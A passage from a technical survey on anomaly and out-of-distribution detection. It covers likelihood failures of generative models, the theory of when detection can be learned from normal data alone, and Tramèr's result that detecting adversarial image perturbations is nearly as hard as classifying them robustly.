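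*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the result by constructing two hidden distributions that differ from each other as well as from normal data. One picks from A less often and the other picks from B less often. The mathematical step is small, but it matters to an operator who wants to discard corrupted images and retrain on new kinds of object, because a single score may not distinguish the two. The paper proposes DISC, which adds noise to an input at several levels, uses a generative model to remove it, and records several measures of how the result differs from the input. With ImageNet photographs as normal data, a small classifier trained on labelled examples sorted anomalies into five kinds with 62% accuracy using these measures, compared with 34% using the combined scores of ten standard detectors. To flag inputs, DISC must still reduce its measures to one number,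 and the proposition applies to that number too.

The hidden distributions need not contain anything harmful, since normal inputs in slightly different proportions can qualify. Still, real scores do trade one kind of anomaly for another. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports these AUROCs for models trained on clothing images:

| Anomalies | Low density | Input complexity | FRL |
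|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16.5% | 93.2% | 90.9% |
| Photographs of scenes | 100% | 50.8% | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% | 49.0% | 100% |

The input-complexity score corrects the density for how well the image compresses. This correction fixes detection of the digits but makes the score fail on the scenes and the noise. FRL, the method the paper introduces, detects all three, though nobody chose these images to defeat it.

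### Typical sets or model error

Researchers disagree about why house numbers get such high densities. Nalisnick and colleagues compare them to the zero vector, which has a high density although samples almost never land there. On this view, the model may be right and density is the wrong score. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the difference between the typical set and the densest region, but propose another test.

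Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in the models. They argue that the source of the CIFAR-10 photographs would never be expected to produce a house number, so a perfect model would give one zero density. If the two sources did overlap, no detector could separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could detect anomalies better than a perfect one. They demonstrated the second consequence by treating one Glow model as the true source of normal data and photographs of celebrities as the anomalies. The true density gave an AUROC of 96%, while a smaller, briefly trained copy of the model gave 98%.

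They also consider the typical set arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, then after many tosses the typical set contains the sequences with about 75% heads and leaves out the all-heads sequence, even though it is the most likely one. Replacing one of the typical sequences with all heads gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability are therefore no reason to prefer it.

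A small model error can make foreign images more probable than normal ones. Suppose that normal data are uniform on a million images and that a model moves 1% of the probability onto 10,000 foreign images. Each foreign image then has a probability of one in a million, and each normal image has 0.99 in a million. The average log-probability of normal images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, and 99% of the model's samples are still normal. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smooth pictures, such as digits, occupy much less of the input space than textured ones.

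Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models like Glow learn correlations between nearby pixels, which are much the same in any collection of images. Zhang and colleagues retrained PixelCNN++ to give clothing a higher likelihood and digits a lower one. The AUROC rose from 9.7% to 100%, while the log-likelihood of new clothing images barely changed, from −1,550 to −1,562. So the network could represent a density that separates the two, but ordinary training had not found it. This remedy requires examples of the anomalies in advance.

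*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) offers a third explanation. The average log-likelihood of a dataset under a model equals minus the KL divergence between them, minus the entropy of the dataset, which measures its variety. A dataset with little variety can therefore get a high likelihood even if it fits the model badly.

Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the image sources are completely separate, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to either one would give every possible image a positive density. Model error still seems the better explanation for house numbers, because a little noise would give them only a tiny density. But the Gaussian example involves no model error, so even a perfect model would not stop a search that picks inputs inside the support of normal data.

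### Scores taken from a classifier

Li and colleagues argue that confidence and distance scores measure the wrong quantity, because neither is the probability that the input came from another source. A confidence score measures only uncertainty about which known label applies.

A classifier is unsure about a normal photograph that shows several objects because several labels fit. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images of classes the network had never seen, scores based on the network's confidence reached an AUROC of only about 60%. On pictures of striped textures, the same kind of score did no better than chance because networks were as confident about the textures as about normal images.

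To estimate the best performance any distance score could reach, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of normal images from those of anomalies. Even with features from the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error on the unseen classes was more than 5%. They call this error irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might reduce it. Existing scores did considerably worse. Using only the feature directions that best revealed a given kind of anomaly raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one kind made the others harder to detect, much as the choice of attributes did for Reiss and colleagues.

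Larger networks help, but only slowly. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the top-probability score accepted 83% of the unseen-class images with a small network and 56% with the largest. Methods that measure a network's uncertainty about its own parameters have a different problem, because this uncertainty shrinks as the network gets more normal data. With unlimited data it would vanish, even though foreign inputs would still exist.

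Giving the classifier an extra "other" class addresses the right question more directly. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

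## When anomaly detection can be learned from normal data alone

Adding an "other" class to a classifier requires examples of anomalies, which many designers don't have. Learning theorists study what an algorithm can guarantee from normal data alone and which assumptions it needs.

A problem is learnable if some algorithm gets close to the lowest possible error once it has enough examples. In ordinary classification, where the training data include labelled examples of both kinds, a problem is learnable exactly when the rules the algorithm chooses from have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that accept one interval of the number line and flag everything else can label any two points in all four ways, but with three points they cannot accept the outer two and flag the middle one, so their VC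 dimension is 2. When the training data contain no anomalies, learnability is no longer equivalent to having a finite VC dimension.

### The learning problem

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, set up the problem as follows. A domain consists of a normal distribution, an anomaly distribution and the share α of anomalies among the test inputs. A domain space is the set of domains that the learner might face. The learner knows the space but not which domain it is in. It sees n normal inputs and then picks a rule h from a fixed class H. The risk of the rule mixes its two errors:

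R_α(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h).

R_in is the false-positive rate and R_out is the share of anomalies that the rule accepts. (The full version also sorts normal inputs into classes, which matters little here.)

Detection is learnable in a domain space if there is one algorithm, and one sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero, such that in every domain the algorithm's risk, averaged over random training samples of size n, exceeds the lowest risk in H by at most ε(n). Normal data contain no information about α, so Fang and colleagues require the guarantee to hold for every α at once.

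### When normal data and anomalies overlap

Let normal inputs be uniform on [0, 2] and anomalies uniform on [1, 3]. Inputs below 1 are normal and inputs above 2 are anomalies, but the two are indistinguishable between 1 and 2. A rule that classifies inputs outside this overlap correctly and accepts a fraction f of those inside it has a false-positive rate of (1 − f)/2 and misses a fraction f/2 of the anomalies.

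| Share of anomalies (α) | Risk if the rule accepts the overlap | Risk if it flags the overlap | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The risk of any single rule is linear in α, the share of anomalies, while the lowest possible risk rises to 0.25 and then falls as α grows. The learner must choose its rule without knowing α, so its expected risk is also linear in α and cannot stay close to the lowest possible risk for every α. A rule that accepts a fraction f is (1 − f)/2 above the optimum when there are almost no anomalies, and f/2 above it when almost all the data are anomalies. These gaps add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, however many examples the learner has.

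Fang and colleagues express this as the linear condition. For every domain and every α,

lowest R_α = (1 − α)·(lowest R_in) + α·(lowest R_out).

In the example, a rule that accepts everything has R_in = 0 and a rule that flags everything has R_out = 0, so the right-hand side is 0. The left-hand side is 0.25 at α = 50%, so the linear condition fails. The condition came from an experiment with a confidence-based detector trained on 15,000 to 25,000 points. The detector's risk changed linearly with α, but the best possible risk did not when the two distributions overlapped. A proof shows that, for a single pair of distributions, detection is learnable if and only if the linear condition holds.

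Anomaly detection is not learnable over the space of all domains, because that space includes pairs of normal and anomalous distributions that overlap. The only exception is a class whose rules all flag the same inputs, so the learner has nothing to choose. A designer who knew α, the fraction of inputs that are anomalous, could avoid the problem by picking the best rule for that α. This helps little against an opponent, who decides how many anomalies to send.

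AUROC does not depend on α, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that learning under AUROC faces a similar obstacle. Suppose normal data produce two points, a and b, equally often, while one source of anomalies always produces a and another always produces b. A score that rates a as more anomalous than b has an AUROC of 75% against the first source and 25% against the second, and the training data are the same in both cases. Their linear condition for AUROC requires the best AUROC against an even mixture of the two sources to equal the average of the best AUROCs against each source, which is 75%. The condition fails because the even mixture is the normal distribution itself, so every score gets 50%.

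### Anomalies that never overlap with normal data

If the supports of normal and anomalous data overlap, some errors are unavoidable, so theorists usually assume that the supports are disjoint. *GradPCA* (2025) likewise recommends defining the task by the support of the normal data.

Disjoint supports do not guarantee that detection is learnable when the rules are too simple. Suppose normal data takes the values 1 and 3 equally often, anomalies always take the value 2, and each rule accepts an interval. Accepting [1, 3] gives no false positives, and accepting only the point 1 misses no anomalies, but no interval does both. At α = 50% the lowest mixed risk is 0.25, so the linear condition fails again. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that detection over all disjoint pairs is not learnable if the class of rules has finite VC dimension, can flag any given point, and has rules that accept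 infinitely many points (or ever larger numbers of them). In ordinary binary classification, by contrast, finite VC dimension makes a class learnable.

A richer class of rules can help when the input space is finite. In that case, if the class contains the rule that accepts everything, detection over all disjoint pairs is learnable exactly when the class also contains every other rule, except possibly the one that flags everything. For fully connected neural networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, Fang and colleagues prove that some architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the input space is finite. Any larger architecture then works too.

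Digital images technically satisfy this condition. Each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photograph has 256 levels, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. The sample size that such a space requires follows from a theorem by Garov and Chaudhuri, in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They define the VC dimension of the domain space as the size of the largest set of points that the domains can divide into normal and anomalous in every possible way. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that no single sample size is enough for every domain when this dimension is infinite and probability can be distributed in any way within each support.

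The proof takes 3N points, of which a random 2N are normal, and gives the learner N examples. At least half of the normal probability and all of the anomaly probability lie on points the learner has not seen, and it cannot tell which of these are normal. If it accepts them all, its risk is α. If it flags them all, its risk is at least (1 − α)/2. No mixture of the two strategies does better, so the learner cannot guarantee a risk below the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. For the set of all possible images, a learner needs at least a third of 10^7398 examples to guarantee a lower risk, so the finite-space theorem is correct but offers no practical reassurance.

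Limiting the number of normal distributions can also make detection learnable. If the domain space contains only finitely many, and the input space is bounded, detection is learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each normal distribution and every ε > 0, the class must contain one rule that is within ε of the lowest false-positive rate and also within ε of the lowest miss rate for every anomaly distribution that might accompany that normal distribution. The condition makes sense because a learner with enough data can identify which of the finitely many normal distributions it faces, and then needs one rule that works against all the anomalies that remain possible. Fang and colleagues argue that this setting fits practice, since researchers build detectors from finitely many datasets. That seems doubtful, because a dataset is only a sample, and infinitely many distributions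 could have produced it.

### One missing point

Fang and colleagues conjectured that disjoint pairs are learnable if the class has finite VC dimension and contains, for each domain, a rule that is nearly best on both kinds of error. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a counterexample that also holds under a weaker definition of learning.

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two notions of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if the desired accuracy and confidence determine a sample size that suffices in every domain. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm may keep drawing examples until a stopping condition is met, as long as it eventually stops. No single sample size then has to suffice for every domain. Both definitions assume that the learner knows α. They show that this knowledge does not change what is learnable when some rule makes no errors, as with disjoint supports.

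In a slightly simplified form of their construction, normal data are uniform on [0, 1] except for a tiny gap, and the anomalies all fall on one point y inside the gap. Each rule accepts all of [0, 1] except a single point, which it flags. No rule flags two points, so the VC dimension is 1, and in every domain the rule that flags y makes no errors.

With a gap one millionth wide and 1,000 examples, the training data differ from uniform data on the whole interval with a probability of at most 0.1%. The learner therefore behaves almost exactly the same wherever the gap is. Let λ be the risk it guarantees. In the domain with its anomaly at y, the risk is at least α times the probability that the learner's rule accepts y, so this probability is at most λ/α. That is true of every y in the interval, which means that the learner accepts on average no more than a share λ/α of the interval, and its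 false-positive rate is at least 1 − λ/α. Ignoring the 0.1%, which shrinks to nothing as the gap narrows,

λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which rearranges to λ ≥ α(1 − α).

If 10% of inputs are anomalies, no learner can guarantee a risk below 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has a risk of 10%. Larger samples do not help because the gap can always be narrower. A learner that decides when to stop does no better, since on uniform data it almost always stops after finitely many examples.

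A theorem from 1989 explains why this class is so hard. Detection with disjoint supports is a case of learning from positive examples, where the learner sees only members of an unknown set and must work out its boundary. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theorem, which states that a class of sets is learnable from positive examples if and only if the class of all finite intersections of its sets has finite VC dimension. Intersections of sets that each lack one point can lack any finite number of points, and the class of these intersections has infinite VC dimension.

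The theorem also identifies classes that are learnable. For example, an engineer may know that a machine runs normally whenever its temperature and pressure each stay within some unknown range. The normal region is then a box. Boxes are learnable because the intersection of two boxes is a box and their VC dimension is 4. The learner accepts the smallest box that contains its examples, which always lies inside the true box, so it never accepts an abnormal reading. Its false-positive rate is at most 5% if at least one example falls in each of four strips, one along each side of the true box, that each hold 1.25% of normal data. The probability that 351 random examples all miss a given strip is about 1.2%, so the probability that they miss any of the four is below 5%, and 351 examples are enough for 95% confidence.

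Suppose instead that the machine is normal whenever some weighted sum of temperature and pressure stays below a limit, with unknown weights. The class of such regions is easy to learn from labelled data, but it is not learnable from normal data alone, because intersections of these regions include every convex polygon and have infinite VC dimension. Intervals are learnable from normal data alone if the normal region is an interval. The example with the points 1, 2 and 3 failed because no interval fitted it.

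### Assumptions and the learners that use them

The procedure that Garov and Chaudhuri recommend generalizes the smallest box. The learner considers every domain that could have produced its examples and accepts only the points that lie outside the anomaly support in all of them. If the assumptions are true, it never accepts an anomaly. We must still prove that its false-positive rate shrinks, and this depends on the assumptions. Each row of the table assumes disjoint supports and something more.

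| Additional assumption | What the learner accepts | Learnable? | With a known limit on the size of the normal region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap wider than a known τ separates anomalies from normal data | Everything within τ of an example | Non-uniformly | Uniformly |
| The anomalies have a density that changes gradually | Every small cube that contains an example | Non-uniformly | Uniformly |
| Normal data have a density that changes gradually | Every small cube that contains enough examples | Non-uniformly | Uniformly |
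| The normal region is convex | The convex hull of the examples | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The normal region is convex and normal data have a density | The convex hull of the examples | Non-uniformly | Still only non-uniformly |

The first learner accepts a union of balls of radius τ, one around each example. It is a nearest-neighbour detector with the threshold at τ. To bound the number of examples it needs, Garov and Chaudhuri cover the normal region with cubes whose diagonal is τ. One example anywhere in a cube makes the learner accept the whole cube, so it has to hit every cube that holds a significant share of normal data. With n dimensions and a normal region of diameter at most R, there are at most

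M = (2√n·R/τ)^n

cubes, and (M/ε)·log(M/δ) examples give a false-positive rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For R/τ = 10 and ε = δ = 5%, two dimensions mean at most 800 cubes and about 155,000 examples. Ten dimensions mean up to 10^18 cubes, and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image up to 10^9353. These are worst cases. If normal data occupy a thin part of the space, far fewer cubes matter, and this is probably part of the reason why nearest-neighbour detectors work on real data at all.

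A density that changes gradually (formally, one that is Hölder continuous with known constants) works much like a gap between the normal and anomaly regions. If the anomaly density is gradual, it must be small just outside the normal region, because it is zero inside. An accepted cube that extends slightly past the normal region therefore contains few anomalies. If the normal density is gradual, any cube that touches the anomaly region contains little normal data, so requiring a minimum number of examples per cube excludes it.

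If the normal region is convex, normal data are sufficient for learning on a line, where the learner accepts everything between its smallest and largest example. In the plane, convexity is not enough, because normal data may lie almost entirely on the edge of a disc. The convex hull of any finite sample then touches the edge only at the examples, so new normal inputs nearly always fall outside it. If normal data have a density, the edge has zero probability and the hull eventually fills the region as examples are added. But no fixed number of examples is enough for every density, because the data can be concentrated arbitrarily close to the edge.

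Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data have properties like those in the table, and because benchmarks test average cases, whereas the theorems assume the worst domain. They expect more positive results from average-case definitions of risk. Such definitions would suit accidental anomalies, but even the worst-case definition is too lenient against an opponent.

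### An opponent who has seen the detector

In all these definitions, the anomalies come from a distribution fixed before the learner produces its rule, whereas a directed search begins after the rule exists.

Ben-David and colleagues study a class that shows how much it matters whether the anomaly is chosen before or after the learner picks its rule. The normal inputs are 1, 2 and one further number i, which may be so rare that it never occurs in the training data. The learner must be proper, meaning that its rule must belong to the class, so it cannot accept only 1 and 2. It therefore also accepts a number picked at random from a long list of N candidates. Any anomaly fixed in advance is accepted with probability at most 1/N, so the learner meets the definition. But an opponent who finds out which number the learner picked can submit it every time and reduce the detection rate to zero. A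 learner that didn't have to be proper would accept only 1 and 2, which would leave such an opponent nothing to exploit.

Randomness can be essential for proper learners. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) proved that a certain class of VC dimension 2 has a randomized proper learner, but that the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute that it has a deterministic one. The class needs an input space vastly larger than the set of whole numbers. On every countable space, three combinatorial conditions determine whether a deterministic proper learner exists, so the result does not affect any detector that runs on a computer.

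Learners that accept only what their assumptions force to be normal withstand an opponent much better. If the assumptions hold, the smallest box, the convex hull and the union of balls accept no anomalies, no matter when the opponent chooses or how hard it searches. The learner for gradual normal densities has the same property with probability 1 − δ, because its proof rules out all the dangerous cubes at once.

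Learning to detect anomalies from normal data alone depends entirely on its assumptions, and normal data cannot confirm the most important ones. A sample may cast doubt on convexity, for example by leaving a large part of its convex hull empty, but it contains no information about how close the nearest anomaly is.

Suppose normal data is uniform on a square of side 1, and the designer assumes a gap of τ = 0.1 between normal and harmful inputs. With enough examples, the union of balls covers the square and a margin around it that is 0.1 wide and has an area of 0.43. Now suppose there is no gap and everything outside the square is harmful. If anomalies are spread evenly over the rest of a surrounding square of side 3, an area of 8, only 5.4% fall in the margin, and the detector catches about 95%. A designer who tested it on such anomalies would have little reason to doubt the gap. But an optimizer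 that searches for a harmful input with a low score ends up in the margin every time, so the detection rate is zero.

A smaller τ makes the margin thinner and the assumption more likely to hold, but halving τ multiplies the number of cubes by 2^n. That is a factor of 4 in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten and about 10^925 for a CIFAR-10 image. The opponent needs only one harmful input within τ of a single training example.

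### Assumptions about how anomalies spread

A gradual anomaly density gives a weaker guarantee, because the learner accepts some anomalies and relies on their being rare. For example, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable for any class of finite VC dimension that contains an error-free rule for each domain, if an even mixture of normal data and anomalies has a density between 1/b and b relative to some finite measure. The upper bound rules out anomalies concentrated in a small region that the learner has wrongly accepted, which is where an optimizer concentrates them.

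Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, use a similar assumption that makes the cost of such concentration explicit. The learner receives normal examples and also unlabelled samples from a reference distribution D. The test distribution D*, which contains both normal inputs and anomalies, must satisfy

D*(S) ≤ (1/σ)·D(S)^(1/q)

for every region S, with known constants σ and q. For q = 1, this means that no region is more than 1/σ times as probable in the test as in the reference. Every class of finite VC dimension is then learnable, including the weighted sums of temperature and pressure that were out of reach before. The reason is that a rule which accepts little of the reference distribution beyond the normal region also misses few anomalies. The required number of samples grows as the VC dimension divided by (εσ)^(2q), where ε is the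 error that the designer will tolerate. The reference distribution does part of the work of the μ that Steinwart and colleagues ask for, but it need only bound the anomalies, not describe them.

Best-of-N sampling satisfies this assumption. Suppose that half of the test inputs are normal and that an opponent chooses each of the others as the best of N harmful candidates. The reference is an equal mix of normal inputs and unselected candidates. The chosen candidate can land in a region only if at least one of the N does, which is at most N times as likely as for a single candidate. The assumption therefore holds with q = 1 and σ = 1/N, and the number of samples the theorem requires grows as N². For N = 512, it is 262,144 times the number required without selection. A learner might need fewer, since this is an upper bound. Because the bound is finite, a designer can in principle prepare for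 a search of known, moderate strength.

The theorem gives no guarantee against a search that follows gradients to the same input every time. Such a search gives that input a positive probability, but a reference distribution with a density gives every individual input a probability of zero, so no value of σ satisfies the theorem's assumption.

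## Detecting perturbed inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

A bounded attacker can choose the worst input within a perturbation radius ε of a normal one, for example by gradient search. These small changes fool ordinary image classifiers so reliably that many researchers turned to a task that looked easier, which was to detect altered images and decline to label them. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, if we ignore computing time, a detector that is robust at radius ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at radius ε/2.

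### Risk with and without a reject option

The robust risk of a classifier f at radius ε is the share of normal inputs x, with correct label y, for which some x̂ within distance ε of x has f(x̂) ≠ y. Since x̂ may be x itself, this includes inputs that f misclassifies without any perturbation.

A detector, in Tramèr's sense, is a classifier that can also answer "reject". A novelty detector placed in front of a classifier makes one, if we treat every flagged input as rejected. Its robust risk with detection is the share of normal inputs x for which either

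- f(x) ≠ y, or
- some x̂ within ε of x gets a label that is neither y nor "reject".

Rejecting an unperturbed input counts as an error, since otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Rejecting a perturbed input counts as a success, as does accepting it and labeling it correctly. In both cases, robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust risk.

### From a detector to a classifier

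Suppose that a detector has robust risk β at radius ε. Tramèr builds from it a classifier that never rejects and whose robust risk at radius ε/2 is at most β. The classifier handles an input in three steps:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, output its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search for any input within ε/2 that the detector accepts, and output the label of that one.
3. If there is none, guess.

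Suppose inputs lie on a line, and every normal input is either 0, with label A, or 10, with label B. A detector labels everything from −1 to 1 as A and everything from 9 to 11 as B, and rejects the rest. It withstands an attacker with a radius of 8, because the attacker can move 0 only as far as 8 and 10 only as far as 2.

The classifier should then withstand a radius of 4. If the attacker moves an input from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it and the classifier searches between 0 and 8. The accepted inputs in that range lie between 0 and 1 and all have label A, so the classifier answers correctly. An input at 5 is ambiguous because the search runs from 1 to 9 and can find either 1, with label A, or 9, with label B. No classifier could do better, because the input may have started at 0 or at 10. But reaching 5 from either point takes a move of 5, which is outside the radius of 4.

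The general proof follows the same steps. Take a normal input x on which the detector is robust at radius ε. The detector gives x its correct label y, and it gives every input within ε of x either the label y or a rejection. The attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is y. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find another accepted input x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

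d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so x′ has label y too. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 wherever the detector is robust at ε. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on unperturbed inputs, because it copies every label that the detector gives.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since two flips never turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. Normal inputs correspond to the valid messages, and the perturbation to the flipped bits.

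### From a classifier to a detector

The converse turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on an input x̂, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the classifier labels differently. It rejects x̂ if it finds one and otherwise outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

Suppose this detector accepts some x̂ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x and x̂. The halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but this step needs a halfway point to exist, as it does under the usual distances between images.

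On the number line, a classifier that labels everything below 5 as A and everything else as B is robust at radius 4. The detector built from it rejects inputs between 1 and 9, much like the original detector. Unlike the original, it also accepts −1,000 as an A. This doesn't raise the robust risk, because no normal input lies within 8 of −1,000.

The new detector rejects any normal input within ε/2 of the classifier's decision boundary, so its accuracy on unperturbed inputs falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

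### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published claims were plausible. If a detector achieves some robust accuracy at radius ε, then a slow classifier can achieve the same robust accuracy at ε/2, and researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors. Tramèr compares this to one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is mistaken, namely that the approach seems to "yield something much stronger and maybe even false".

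For the many papers that reported only error rates, Tramèr started from 100% and subtracted the classifier's ordinary error, the detector's false-positive rate and the share of perturbed images the detector missed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20% and missed 19% of the perturbed images, and its classifier was wrong 5% of the time, which leaves 56%. This method may subtract some images twice, so the real claims were probably somewhat stronger.

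The table gives seven of the comparisons. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The other metric is the largest change to any one pixel value, where 1/255 is one level of brightness. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier figures are the best that Tramèr could find or measure at the time.

| Images | Metric | Detector's radius | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the radius |
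|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Straight-line | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Largest change | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Largest change | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known one. The two exceptions are the 66% and 30% entries in the table. The 81% claim is for a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, and the 76% claim on ImageNet is for an early detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who also proposed the confidence baseline. The MNIST claim cannot be right, because a radius of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so the attacker can replace one digit with another.

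None of the papers mentioned a breakthrough in classification. Most tested their detector only on fixed attacks and concluded that it would stop any attack. Some tried adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones, and later attacks broke many of the 14 detectors. The same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks appears in *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, which studies networks with an added "none of the above" class. The original versions of seven well-known attacks on image classifiers and one on a language classifier fail against these networks, but results with adapted versions suggest that the extra class alone does not solve the problem.

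Certified figures cannot be inflated in this way, because each one rests on a proof about the specific network. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites has a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% at 8/255. With both radii doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%. Both pairs are close, but Tramèr considers the match weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone with unlimited computing power could certify a robust classifier by checking every input within the radius, so a slow classifier with a record certificate would not be surprising.

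### Is a slow classifier surprising?

The audit is persuasive only if a very slow robust classifier would be nearly as remarkable as a fast one, and Tramèr thinks it would be. For one artificial problem, researchers have proved that better robustness requires more data, regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on perturbed images reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images, so they seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only to label images, after training.

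Later results weaken this argument a little, because computing power can evidently replace some real data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the best model trained without extra real photographs had a robust accuracy of 64.58% in March 2021, using one million synthetic images. Later that year, a model with 100 million synthetic images reached 66.10%. In April 2026 the leader, which also used no extra photographs, had 73.71% with 300 million synthetic images.

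Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the leading model, measured how robustness grows with network size and with the amount and quality of data in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Robust accuracy would level off near 90% in any case. In their small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack changes some images so much that the original label no longer fits. If 90% is a true ceiling for classifiers at 8/255, then by the theorem it is also a ceiling for detectors at 16/255.

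More recent gains are small. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, retested the leading model and got 74.1%, then raised it to 76.4% by adding a final step that classifies by distance. Even a strong classifier can score lower under an attack designed for it. RobustBench lists one modified version of the leader at 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an adapted attack.

Classifiers still have not matched the robustness implied by the detector claims of 2018 and 2019. A detector with 81% robust accuracy at radius 20/255 would imply a classifier with the same accuracy at 10/255. Since a classifier's robust accuracy cannot be higher at 10/255 than at 8/255, that classifier would also reach at least 81% at 8/255, which would beat Wang's figure and set a record.

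### What carries over and what does not

The slow classifier is impractical because its search covers every image within ε/2 of the input. For a CIFAR-10 image at a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to nine levels, which makes about 10^2931 images. Gradient methods may well find an accepted image among them, but they are not guaranteed to. Tramèr doubts that this construction has an efficient version. The converse is easier to approximate, because a certified classifier already tests whether its label is constant within a radius. A detector can reject inputs that fail this test, although it will also reject some safe ones.

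Since the construction takes the trained detector as it is, it needs no further training examples. Results about how much data robust classification requires therefore apply to detectors as well, and so do proofs that accuracy and robustness conflict on certain problems. If every classifier with a given accuracy has a robust risk of at least β at radius ε, every detector with that accuracy has a robust risk of at least β at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, apparently by mistake. On the line, no classifier is robust at radius 5, but the detector is robust at 8 and so also at 2.5.)

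Results about computing time do not carry over from robust classification to robust detection. Cryptographers have constructed problems where a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn it. An efficient robust detector for such a problem would imply only a slow robust classifier, which is consistent with those constructions.

### The cost of a rejection

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that rejecting perturbed inputs is often undesirable. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. They cite a detector for MNIST digits that rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% against perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 0.4. But for 99.3% of the test images, it also rejected some perturbation of 0.02 or less,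 so an attacker who only wanted to make the detector useless could do so with tiny changes.

Their definition counts a rejection as an error if the input has moved by at most αε, and as free beyond that. Setting α = 0 gives Tramèr's definition, and α = 1 gives the robust risk of an ordinary classifier. For problems with two classes, they take any classifier and reject every input within δε of its decision boundary. The error of the resulting detector is at most the classifier's robust risk at radius

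ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

A normal input that the detector wrongly rejects after a move of αε must have started within (α + δ)ε of the boundary. One that ends up accepted with the wrong label has crossed the boundary and gone at least δε past it, so it started within (1 − δ)ε. The best choice makes the two terms equal, with δ = (1 − α)/2, and then

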